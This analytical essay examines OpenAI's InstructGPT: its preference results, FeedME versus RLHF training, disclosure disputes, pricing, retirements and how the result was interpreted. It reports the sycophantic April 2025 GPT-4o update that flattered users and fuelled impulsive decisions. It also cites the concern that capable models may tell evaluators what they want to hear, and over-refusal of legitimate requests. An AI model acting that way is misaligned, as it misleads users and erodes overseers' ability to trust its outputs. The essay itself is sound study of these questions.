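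OpenAI got a different result in 2022, when the 1.3B InstructGPT beat GPT-3 even though GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. One possible reason is that OpenAI's prompt was not very good, since two researchers had spent an hour each writing candidates. Another is that Llama 2 was a stronger base model and could use a prompt better. A prompt as long as URIAL's would also have filled half of GPT-3's 2,048-token limit. The size ratio between the models was 10 to 1 in Lin and colleagues' experiment and 135 to 1 in OpenAI's. Lin and colleagues also used a language model to do the scoring, though it agreed with people's pairwise choices 87.8% of the time. Their experiment makes it plausible that a better prompt would have narrowed InstructGPT's lead, but it can't show whether GPT-3 would have won.

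Lin and colleagues found that models using URIAL were still weak at mathematics and programming, and said that tuning might be necessary for those tasks. They also found cases where tuning had made answers worse. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B gave the correct answer that Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the tuned version answered that it had not.

A small tuned model can beat a larger base model on benchmarks too, if its training data resembles them. *INSTRUCTEVAL* (Chia, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested more than ten openly available models on five problem-solving benchmarks, including DROP, on which InstructGPT had scored worse than GPT-3. Flan-T5, which Google had trained on 15 million examples from academic tasks, averaged 47.4 at 3 billion parameters. The untuned T5 averaged 21.3 at 11 billion. Vicuna 13B, which was trained on conversations with ChatGPT,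 gained only 1.0 point over its base model.

Chia and colleagues concluded that people with limited resources should put more effort into instruction data than into model size, but their writing test shows a limit to this advice. ChatGPT scored the models' writing from 1 to 5 for relevance to the prompt, giving the 11B Flan-T5 2.58 and a related model trained on varied instructions generated by GPT-3 3.51. The related model was worse at problem solving, though (45.3 against 50.8). OpenAI had seen the same pattern when its labelers gave poor ratings to the GPT-3 models it had trained on academic tasks. Each kind of training data mostly improved performance on the kind of test it resembled, so neither result shows that the smaller model had become better in general.

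### Do preference scores measure alignment?

If preference ratings measure alignment, a model's rating should reflect something besides its general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into a single capability score, weighting them so that the models' scores differed as much as possible. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking by other measures, including two that the field used for alignment: Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and MT-Bench, in which a language model scores answers to 80 conversation questions.

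Among chat models, the capability ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena and 0.79 with MT-Bench, where 1 means an identical ranking. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the two alignment scores tracked capability about as closely as the capability benchmarks tracked each other. The alignment scores also correlated with the amount of computing used to train a model (0.62 and 0.80).

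Ren and colleagues argued that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They also described the argument that researchers had reduced human values to preferences about business tasks such as summarization, editing and code completion, so that "alignment" had come to mean satisfying customers. This argument is close to the product interpretation of InstructGPT and fits the kinds of task in OpenAI's test prompts.

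The 2022 result, in which a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters won, is compatible with these correlations. Ren and colleagues compared chat models, all of which had some form of instruction training. Once every model answers the question, people (and automatic judges) tend to prefer the more capable one. OpenAI compared a model with this training to one without it, and the training mattered more than size. The correlations count against treating a high preference score as evidence of a separate property called alignment, but they do not show that human feedback made the 1.3B model more capable.

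### Public preference leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023, made OpenAI's kind of comparison public and ongoing. Visitors type their own prompts and vote on the answers, and the site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley-Terry model. AI companies came to value a high ranking, which gave them a reason to train for it.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Because every score has some random error, publishing only the best one raises a company's score even if the versions are equally good. With 27 identical models, the best score would on average be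 too high by about two standard deviations of that error.

The companies also received very different amounts of data. Google's models took part in an estimated 19.2% of comparisons and OpenAI's in 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7%. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of this data by training versions of a model with increasing amounts of it. As Arena data rose from 0% to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate on a test set of Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that their study grew out of that experience.

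InstructGPT had a similar advantage over GPT-3, because its training prompts resembled the test prompts. The Arena experiment suggests that familiarity with a test's typical requests can greatly improve a model's results without any increase in its size. But OpenAI's result hardly changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. OpenAI also published results for all its model sizes and training methods, so the 1.3B model's win was not a lucky result picked from many unpublished ones.

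*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from the Arena study that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical requests, not how well models do long and consequential tasks. The point about tasks is also a fair criticism of the 2022 comparison, in which labelers judged single answers to single prompts. The claim about persuasion goes further than the Arena study, which was about unequal access and overfitting. The findings on confident wording and imitation support that claim better than the Arena study does.

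### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later encountered the limits of preference data when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects of the changes, which included some to the model's memory of past conversations.

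OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, which it later called "the wrong call". None of its checks before release tested for sycophancy. Afterwards, it promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user preference data looked good.

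The GPT-4o episode shows a drawback of having users rate answers to their own prompts, which OpenAI had not done for InstructGPT. Users may reward answers that tell them they are right, while paid labelers have little reason to enjoy flattery meant for someone else. OpenAI's 2022 method was therefore probably less prone to this problem, though the labelers could still have rewarded an agreeable tone.

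Deciding whose preferences count also became harder as the number of users grew. InstructGPT's preference data had come from about 40 labelers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI wrote that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

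## The new API defaults and the models customers received

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI replaced GPT-3 with instruction-following models as the default in its API. It called them InstructGPT, the name Ouyang and colleagues also used for the models they compared with GPT-3. But these were two different sets of models, and OpenAI had trained them with different methods. Many people outside the company did not realise this until the end of the year.

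### From davinci-instruct-beta to text-davinci-003

OpenAI sold GPT-3 in four sizes, named ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. In January 2021, it released its instruction-following model, davinci-instruct-beta, in beta.

The models that became the default a year later were text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001, one for each size. OpenAI released text-davinci-002 during 2022 and text-davinci-003 near the end of that year.

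Text-davinci-002 was more than a retrained text-davinci-001, and OpenAI later put it in a new series, GPT-3.5. *openai models overview gpt 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's documentation, lists training data up to June 2021 and a limit of 4,097 tokens, twice GPT-3's, for both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so OpenAI had almost certainly pretrained the newer models on newer text, and human feedback can't explain all of their advantage over davinci.

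### What OpenAI disclosed

In a footnote to its announcement's sentence about the new defaults, OpenAI wrote that the models on the API were "updated versions trained using the same human feedback data", with a "similar but slightly different training method" that it would describe in a forthcoming publication. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022), a fact sheet that accompanied the paper, repeats this in almost the same words. In neither place did OpenAI name the method or explain the difference.

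The main text of OpenAI's announcement, read alone, gives the impression that customers received the paper's models. It described the three training steps ending in PPO, called the resulting models InstructGPT, and then said that "these InstructGPT models" had been in beta for more than a year and were now the default. This can't be literally true of the paper's models, because they were trained on prompts that customers had sent to the beta.

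OpenAI named the training method in late 2022, on a page titled "Model index for researchers" that it has since taken down. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a study of summarization, reproduces the page's entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with "FeedME", which it defined as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. For text-davinci-003, it used PPO with reward models trained on human comparisons.

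OpenAI also listed text-davinci-001, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001 under FeedME, though the index did not at first cover text-ada-001. So at least three of the four models that became defaults in January 2022 had not been through the reinforcement learning step behind the InstructGPT paper's main result. Customers first got a model trained by that method about ten months later, with text-davinci-003.

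### How FeedME works

*SuperHF* (2023), a paper on alternatives to RLHF, expands the name as "feedback made easy". The method starts like InstructGPT's training, with labelers writing example answers to prompts. Models that OpenAI has already trained then answer prompts too. Labelers rate these answers from 1 to 7, and OpenAI keeps only those rated 7. Finally, it fine-tunes a model to predict the text of the human examples and the answers it kept, one token at a time.

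The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning:

$$\text{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *N* is the number of examples, *x_i* is a prompt, *y_i* is the human-written or top-rated answer to it, and π_φ is the probability that the model in training assigns to that answer. The formula contains no reward, so human judgment affects training only through the choice of examples, and every example has the same weight per token.

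Suppose a labeler rates four answers to one prompt 7, 6, 4 and 2. FeedME trains only on the answer rated 7, so the answer rated 6 has no more influence than the one rated 2. A reward model would learn from all six pairs of answers. If the best answer were rated 6, FeedME would use none of them, while the reward model would still learn from the ranking.

A larger difference is that PPO uses a reward model, which can score answers that no person has read, so the model being trained can try new answers and learn from both the good and the bad ones. With FeedME, a person has to read every answer that might go into the training set, and the set doesn't change as the model improves. FeedME makes poor answers rarer only because the model's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others.

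With unlimited data, a FeedME model would learn to write what the earlier models wrote, except the answers that labelers rated below 7. If those models gave a top-rated answer one time in five, the new model would give one nearly every time. It would seldom write anything that neither the earlier models nor the labelers could have written. PPO can move further from its starting point, but it can also over-optimize against its reward model, which FeedME can't do because it doesn't use one.

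Asked on Twitter which models wrote the top-rated answers, Jan Leike replied that they came from "a mix of previously trained models", with probably very few from base models. His reply leaves open whether some of those models had been trained with PPO. If so, the FeedME models learned some of the effects of PPO by imitation, and the models in the paper differed less from the ones customers received than the names of the training methods suggest.

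OpenAI did not explain why it published results for PPO-ptx but sold models made with FeedME. Saving compute is a plausible reason, because FeedME is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which took about a twelfth as much compute as PPO-ptx for the 175B model.

It is hard to say how much quality customers lost. In the paper, reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning, but the supervised models were trained only on human-written answers, without the top-rated samples. In its 2023 documentation, OpenAI described text-davinci-002 as having "similar capabilities" to text-davinci-003. The two may have differed in more than their training method, so even comparing them directly would not settle the question.

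In an experiment closer to the question, *SuperHF* fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA on the preferred answer from each of 49,516 pairs, to imitate FeedME, and then trained it further with RLHF. RLHF raised the average reward only marginally. The imitation is loose because the better of two answers may still be bad, whereas OpenAI kept only answers with the top rating. The pairs also came from the data used to train the reward model, which probably made the FeedME-style model score well before RLHF.

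### How outsiders found out

Janus, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, had written a post about text-davinci-002's tendency towards *mode collapse*, meaning that it kept producing a few particular outputs where many others would have been just as reasonable. In the title, Janus blamed RLHF. This was a natural guess, because next-token prediction trains a model to spread its probabilities over everything that might plausibly come next, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever scores best.

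In late 2022 several sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus corrected the earlier claim that it had, quoted a footnote from OpenAI's announcement that janus had found only that day, and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. Janus had attributed the model's behaviour to RLHF in conversations with dozens of people over several months, and none had objected. The same assumption was common on Twitter and in other articles.

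The correction changed the explanation for the model's behavior, but most of the observations still held. RLHF models also showed mode collapse, so janus concluded that more than one training method could cause it. One commenter suggested that the two causes might be the same, because supervised fine-tuning could have copied an RLHF model's habits if that model had written the top-rated samples. OpenAI published the model index soon afterwards, and another commenter linked to it under the correction.

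### The dispute over disclosure

In February 2025 a LessWrong poster accused OpenAI of having lied about its research, based on how it used the name InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had defined InstructGPT as the models trained with PPO, but OpenAI's documentation then applied the name to models that had not been trained that way.

Another user replied that OpenAI had not explicitly lied, but agreed that anyone who did not read the documentation very carefully could easily have mistaken text-davinci-002 for the paper's InstructGPT. This user also agreed that the company had done little to clear things up, although individual researchers had. The accuser asked for one example of someone who had read it correctly between the announcement and the index. The accuser maintained that OpenAI had been at least extremely misleading for those ten months, but was less sure about the period after the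 index.

The evidence better supports calling the announcement misleading than calling it a lie. OpenAI attached the footnote to the sentence that would otherwise have been false, and repeated the point in the model card. But the announcement called RLHF its core technique, and "slightly different" was a generous description of a method with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Researchers had the most reason to object because they drew conclusions about RLHF from models trained without it, whereas customers could judge the models by using them.

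### How outsiders estimated the models' sizes

OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the API models, which determine whether customers could buy anything like the 1.3B model. Brown and colleagues had reported how GPT-3 models of every size scored on standard tests. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, ran the API's base models on some of the same tests and estimated their sizes by looking for the closest match.

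| API model | HellaSwag score | Closest GPT-3 model | Its HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 43.4 | 350M | 43.6 |
| babbage | 54.5 | 1.3B | 54.7 |
| curie | 68.5 | 6.7B | 67.4 |
| davinci | 78.1 | 175B | 78.9 |

The match is convincing for babbage, since the next smaller GPT-3 model scored 51.0 and the next larger one 62.8. Three other measures of language ability gave similar results. EleutherAI called the evidence suggestive but not "ironclad", because its versions of the tests differed slightly from OpenAI's and OpenAI might have been changing its models.

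The method is less precise for davinci because HellaSwag scores rose only 8 points between the 13B and 175B models. If they rose steadily with the logarithm of size, an error of one point would change the size estimate by nearly 40%. Still, Ouyang and colleagues later reported HellaSwag scores for the 1.3B and 175B GPT-3 models that were within half a point of those EleutherAI had measured for babbage and davinci.

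The estimates apply to the base models, but text-babbage-001 presumably had the same size as babbage, which would make it the product closest to the paper's 1.3B InstructGPT.

### Prices and the flagship model

When OpenAI switched the defaults, its instruction-following models cost between $0.0008 and $0.06 per thousand tokens, according to *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT 3 by two thirds* gives the same price range for GPT-3 before September 2022. The table converts The Decoder's figures to prices per million tokens.

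| Model | Estimated size | Until September 2022 | From 1 September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 350M | $0.80 | $0.40 |
| babbage | 1.3B | $1.20 | $0.50 |
| curie | 6.7B | $6 | $2 |
| davinci | 175B | $60 | $20 |

Davinci at first cost 50 times as much as babbage, so a business that used 10 million tokens a month would have paid $600 for davinci and $12 for the babbage-sized model. After the price cut, davinci cost 40 times as much. If the paper's result had carried over to the product, a customer using plain davinci for everyday requests could have switched to text-babbage-001, gotten answers people preferred, and saved 98%.

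OpenAI's announcement did not specify which model size was the default, but its other pages consistently put davinci at the top. On OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) page that September, davinci was the "most powerful" base model and ada the "fastest". OpenAI (2023) used the same labels for the instruction-following models the following March and gave babbage no label. In its mid-2023 documentation, OpenAI recommended text-davinci-003 over the three smaller sizes for "better quality, longer output, and consistent instruction-following". The flagship was therefore the 175B-class model (or, from text-davinci-002 on, a successor whose size OpenAI did not disclose), and the 1.3B-class model was a budget option.

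For most customers, the more important comparison was between two models at the same price. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives a final price of $20 per million tokens for both davinci and text-davinci-001, and $0.50 for both babbage and text-babbage-001, so customers got the instruction training at no extra charge. The paper's 85% win rate between models of equal size is therefore closer to what the switch offered them than the 1.3B result is, though it also comes from a model that OpenAI did not sell.

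In March 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, a chat model whose performance it described as "on par with Instruct Davinci". It cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of the flagship text-davinci-003 and a thirtieth of what the davinci models had cost in January 2022. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, so the lower price may have come from a smaller model, more efficient software, lower margins or some mixture of these.

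### What customers chose

OpenAI does not appear to have published usage figures for each model, so the evidence about customers' choices is indirect. The Playground prompts in the InstructGPT study show demand for instruction-following models while GPT-3 was still the default, but those users were trying models by hand, and the study doesn't separate them by model size.

OpenAI's later decisions suggest that base models became a niche product. It kept selling them after 2022, but on its page for davinci-002, the last large one, it says that the model has no instruction training and that "most customers should use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4". In September 2025 it listed davinci-002 in a group of older models with declining usage. The group included gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-following model, so the decline also reflects a general move to newer models.

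### The retirements

OpenAI announced on 6 July 2023 that it would retire its older text-completion models, and it shut them down on 4 January 2024. It recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement for all six remaining InstructGPT models, from text-ada-001 to text-davinci-003. Customers who had paid $0.40 per million tokens were directed to the same model as those who had paid $20.

OpenAI shut down the original base models on the same day. It recommended babbage-002 as the replacement for ada and babbage, and davinci-002 for curie and davinci. Davinci-002 cost $2 per million tokens, a tenth of davinci's final price. Customers could use the original models only through the API, so after January 2024 outside researchers could no longer compare davinci with text-babbage-001.

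On 26 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would shut down babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 28 September 2026. It set a later date, 23 October 2026, for versions that customers had fine-tuned. Its *Deprecations* page still showed the September date in the summer of 2026. By November OpenAI had removed the three models from its list of upcoming shutdowns. This fits the schedule but does not confirm the shutdowns, because the list omits completed ones.

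Some customers objected when OpenAI announced the October shutdowns. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one asked the company to keep the fine-tuned models that many users had spent a lot of time adapting to their needs. Another planned to move to openly available models instead of fine-tuning with OpenAI again. OpenAI recommended replacing its last two base models with gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini, both of which follow instructions.

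## How OpenAI interpreted the result

OpenAI described the 1.3B result as progress on alignment. Its documents and staff also called InstructGPT a commercial success and a cheaper way to improve a language model than making it bigger. Most of these statements date from 2022, and a few are later recollections.

### The claims of January 2022

Ouyang and colleagues open their abstract by stating that making language models bigger "does not inherently make them better at following a user's intent". They then report that human evaluators preferred the 1.3B model's outputs to those of the 175B GPT-3 on OpenAI's own set of prompts.

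OpenAI's tweet on the day of the announcement, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reproduced, left the conditions out. It described the new models as "better at following human intent than a 100x larger model", safer and more truthful. These claims don't all hold for the same model, because the comparison with a 100x larger model is about the 1.3B model, which labelers rated slightly worse on truthfulness than the untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

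In the paper's discussion, the researchers drew four lessons for alignment research. Tuning had cost little compared with pretraining. The models followed some kinds of instruction that the labelers had hardly covered. Mixing in web text had removed most of the losses on academic tests. And the researchers had now tried an alignment technique on systems with paying customers, whereas earlier work had mostly been theoretical or had used small artificial problems and academic datasets. OpenAI stressed the last point too, writing in the announcement that it had never before applied its alignment research to its product. (As far as OpenAI has disclosed, the product got the labelers' examples and ratings but not the reinforcement learning.)

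The researchers also addressed the objection that companies already fine-tuned models on human data before selling them. They answered that a company does this to make a model perform well at its own particular use, while OpenAI was trying to align a general-purpose model. A labeler comparing two answers can't see why either model was trained, so the preference test gives the same result whether the training is interpreted as alignment or as product improvement.

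OpenAI's larger worry about the alignment tax was that a high one might lead developers to leave future, highly capable systems unaligned. OpenAI was not quite consistent about the size of the tax on the day of the announcement. It wrote near the top of the announcement that it did not have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities, as measured by academic tests, but further down it listed the tax as a limitation. Leike told Kahn that InstructGPT did not perform quite as well as GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks, which is closer to the published scores.

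### Whether training "unlocks" what GPT-3 already had

OpenAI claimed that fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities the model already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so could teach the model little that was new. The share of human-written text was far smaller than 2%. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly half a million times as many as the labelers' example answers contained.

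The best support for the claim comes from tasks that were rare in the training data. Less than 4% of the data was in languages other than English, and very little of it was code, yet the 175B InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do this too, but it needed more careful prompting. These results are what one would expect if the model already had the knowledge and tuning taught it a general habit of answering.

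The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers did not measure these behaviours and relied on samples and their own experience with the model. The model often replied in English to a request in another language, and its printed answer to the code question was not quite correct.

Long Ouyang, the paper's first author, discussed this in a talk for Scale AI, which had supplied some of the labelers. Andresen (2022), in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, summarized the talk for Scale. Ouyang was not sure whether the wider abilities came from the training method. He suspected they came from the variety of the training data, which reflected the range of things customers used the models for. If so, supervised fine-tuning on equally varied data might have produced much the same effect.

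The 1.3B model's film-review scores are a clearer case of fine-tuning bringing out an ability the model already had, since the untuned model did at least as well when its prompt included examples.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, a model of 1.3 billion parameters already had enough ability to satisfy labelers on much of what customers asked for, while much of GPT-3's ability was going unused. The result would not then mean that the small model had acquired GPT-3's abilities.

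### Was feedback a better investment than size?

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that human feedback made models more helpful to users than a 100-fold increase in size did. They concluded that "right now" it was more cost-effective to invest in aligning existing models than to train larger ones, at least for the mix of tasks OpenAI's customers had. Ouyang repeated the point in his talk, and Andresen put it under a heading that advised readers to invest in human feedback rather than bigger models. Scale sold human feedback, so it had an interest in that advice.

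The claim holds up on labelers' preferences. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, a gain that came from training alone. The gain from size alone was smaller. The 175B InstructGPT beat few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time, and the 1.3B InstructGPT was stronger than few-shot GPT-3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 175B InstructGPT would therefore beat the 1.3B one less than 71% of the time, despite having 135 times as many parameters.

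InstructGPT's training improved answers more than the extra size did, but size still helped. The larger InstructGPT models did better than the 1.3B one, so a company that wanted the best answers would use both. OpenAI did this with its flagship instruction-following model, which was the size of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model.

The compute figures make tuning the 175B model look more than 50 times cheaper than pretraining it, but they leave out the cost of labor. OpenAI later put the human feedback at about 20,000 hours, equivalent to a team of 40 working full-time for about three months. Leike gave a fuller estimate in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post he wrote while at OpenAI, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. His "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT's total development cost, including researchers, labelers, code and compute, was 5–20% of GPT-3's. That would make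 InstructGPT 5 to 20 times cheaper to develop than GPT-3, which is still a good bargain but a much smaller saving than the compute figures suggest.

Leike added that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. This weakens the argument that the 1.3B result means a company should train and tune a small model instead of building a large one. Pretraining a 1.3B model takes somewhat under 1% of the compute that GPT-3 took. If tuning cost 5% of GPT-3's budget or more, a developer starting from nothing would spend several times as much on tuning the small model as on pretraining it, though this is only a rough guide because it compares compute with total costs. The spending makes more sense when it improves a large model or several models at once, as it did at OpenAI. Leike similarly concluded that the higher cost of a larger model justifies a larger team working on its alignment.

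OpenAI's advice also went beyond its evidence, which showed the benefit of a first round of human feedback on models that had never had any. A company deciding what to fund next needs to know how much a second round would add, which the experiment didn't test. If training mainly unlocks existing abilities, later rounds should help less, because there is less left to unlock. The size comparison has the same limitation, since OpenAI compared 1.3B with 175B, while its managers in 2022 were deciding whether to build something larger than 175B.

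The opposite conclusion holds for customers who need accuracy more than a pleasant, relevant answer. Tuning closed almost none of the small model's gap with GPT-3 on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, and more feedback of the same kind might not have closed it either. The researchers' qualification about their customers' tasks was therefore important, but other people tended to leave it out when they repeated the claim.

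### What staff told the press and customers

OpenAI's leaders did not choose between the three interpretations in their interviews that January. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever told Kahn that alignment was critical to the company's mission because general-purpose AI "must not just be smart, but safe". He told Axios that following operators' intentions, "stated and unstated", would matter more as AI systems took on more responsibility.

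He gave a more commercial argument in an interview for VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, saying that "from a simple market perspective" the safer, more aligned models were doing much better. He also predicted that working on alignment would keep making OpenAI's models more capable and intelligent. This is the capability interpretation, from the person best placed to know how OpenAI saw its research. It makes alignment hard to separate from ordinary progress, since a method that always improves the product would be worth using even if no one cared about safety.

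Leike told VentureBeat that about half of the API's traffic already went through InstructGPT before it became the default. Customers had to select those models deliberately, and many had built applications around prompts written for GPT-3, so half is a large share. This usage is better evidence of what paying customers wanted than labelers' ratings are. But the figure covers all model sizes together, so it doesn't measure demand for the 1.3B-class model, and a few heavy users could account for much of it.

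In March 2022, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* went further, stating that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" the InstructGPT models to the base models. It gave no numbers, and InstructGPT had been the default for five weeks, so some of its use came from customers who had never made a choice. The post, whose eight authors included Leike, offered InstructGPT as an example of safety research that also has commercial value. It said that customers like models that stay on task and are less likely to produce something harmful or wrong, and that they no longer have to fill part of the model's limited input with examples.

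The same post was more cautious than Sutskever about the future, warning that safety and commercial value will not always go together. More powerful systems may take longer to evaluate and align, which would delay profits. The post also said that what helps a user can harm everyone else. Its example was fully automated copywriting, which benefits the people publishing the text but can fill the internet with poor information. Copywriting was a typical use of OpenAI's API.

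### From research project to product

OpenAI stated its motives most clearly in the March 2022 post, where it wrote that the InstructGPT models "were not originally motivated by commercial considerations" and that the aim was progress on long-term alignment problems. Two people who worked on InstructGPT have described its history, and their accounts only partly agree with this explanation.

Paul Christiano, who led the research before Leike, gave his account in early 2023. He had been writing about training AI systems on human evaluations since 2015, and he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most researchers he spoke to then thought the idea was impractical because human judgments were too expensive. Christiano also expected deeper problems, such as people being unable to judge the consequences of a capable system's actions. He wanted to get the simple version working so that others would take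 those problems seriously and work on fixes.

Christiano at first considered using computer-generated feedback as a stand-in for human judgments. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to people, which led to the 2017 work with simulated robots and Atari games. A prototype with language models that year did not look promising enough to expand. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but building the software took much longer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who wanted to use human feedback as a step towards having AI systems debate each other, started a larger team to work on language models. The team completed its first project in 2019.

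When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. Its next project was the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues, which Christiano described as polishing the earlier result until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead this effort, which became a separate team. Others stayed on research, including work on tasks where people need an AI system's help to judge the answer. Christiano left at the start of 2021, about when the first instruction-following model reached customers, and Leike took over the research team. The author note in Ouyang and colleagues reflects this arrangement, calling InstructGPT a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team and naming both Lowe and Leike as team leads.

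In a talk that Scale posted in September 2022, Ouyang said the team had worked on human feedback "as just a research direction" for a while before OpenAI began selling GPT-3. When the company was about to launch the API, a team member suggested developing an easier way for people to use the models. Ouyang said that making the original models reliable enough for commercial applications took a surprising amount of work and was sometimes impossible. According to Andresen, the team got promising early results with reinforcement learning and then put much more effort into it.

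These accounts can be reconciled if OpenAI's statement is about the method, since human feedback came from alignment research, years before there was a product. But by Ouyang's account, the decision to train GPT-3 to follow instructions came up because the company was about to have customers who would find the base model hard to use. "Not originally motivated by commercial considerations" fairly describes Christiano's reasons for starting but leaves out a good part of Ouyang's story. None of the three sources describes a conflict between safety and product staff over InstructGPT. The two groups had little reason for one in early 2022, because the same change served both.

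### The August 2022 plan and later views

Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on InstructGPT, described its place in OpenAI's plans in *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022). OpenAI planned to train AI systems with human feedback, then train systems to help people evaluate other systems, and finally train systems to do alignment research. InstructGPT was the main evidence for the first stage.

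OpenAI wrote that there was "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in this kind of training. As proof, it pointed out that people preferred InstructGPT to a model 100 times larger, and that tuning it took 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The preference result is for the 1.3B model, while the compute figure is for the 175B one. The statement is still true, because a smaller model takes less compute to tune, but a reader would naturally assume that both facts describe the same model.

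The post also describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as OpenAI's main technique for aligning its "deployed language models today". This is harder to defend, because FeedME, the method used to train the flagship model and most of the others at the time, involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers may have been using the term loosely for anything trained on human ratings. Even so, the post appeared seven months after the announcement, and outsiders who read it had good reason to believe that the models they were using had been trained as the paper described.

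In the post, OpenAI was more candid about quality, reporting that some customers found InstructGPT's responses significantly less creative than the base models', which it had not noticed from running public benchmarks. The labelers' comparison was unlikely to reveal this either, because a labeler saw only one answer from each model to a given prompt. A model that writes nearly the same story every time can still win if the story is good.

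Leike, Schulman and Wu saw the result as limited evidence about alignment and did not claim to have solved it. They considered aligning the API much easier than aligning artificial general intelligence, because people can check most of the answers customers ask for and the models aren't smarter than the people checking. A more capable model might learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. They did not expect human feedback to be enough on its own, and described it as a building block for methods in which AI systems help people with the checking. They also wrote that the lessons from InstructGPT might not be directly useful if AI progress involved sudden jumps.

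In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argued that alignment made models more usable, so its tax on usability was negative. He wrote that base models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", and that tuning makes them better for most purposes. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of a similar size, he wrote, and probably would even if OpenAI spent much more compute on running the base models, for example by generating several answers and picking the best. He cited the 1.3B model's win over few-shot GPT-3 as another example. He cautioned that the comparison did not count content restrictions, which could make a model less useful by causing it to refuse legitimate requests. He also counted time as a tax. OpenAI had taken about nine months to get from the pretrained GPT-3 to a sufficiently aligned model, though by the time of the post it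 could do so in about three.

Leike gave the result more weight in a 2023 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He recalled that InstructGPT had worked "so much better than I ever had hoped for", which he gave as one reason for optimism about aligning far more capable systems. He accepted that the technique would not itself align a superintelligence, but argued that if researchers had failed to align even the models they had, everyone should have become more pessimistic, so success should make them more optimistic.

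The logic is sound, but success and failure need not change beliefs by the same amount. Suppose someone who thinks alignment is tractable would have given InstructGPT a 90% chance of working, and a pessimist 70%. Failure would then have cut the odds that the optimist is right by two-thirds, while success raises them by only about 30%. How much the result should count depends on how surprising it was. It surprised Leike, so he had reason to update more than someone who had always expected human feedback to work on models weaker than the people judging them.

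## How people outside OpenAI interpreted the result

Journalists covered InstructGPT in early 2022 mainly as a better-behaved GPT-3, while some machine learning researchers saw a way to get the same performance from a far smaller model. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, people who feared advanced AI began to argue over whether the alignment work behind InstructGPT had made such AI arrive sooner.

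### Press coverage in early 2022

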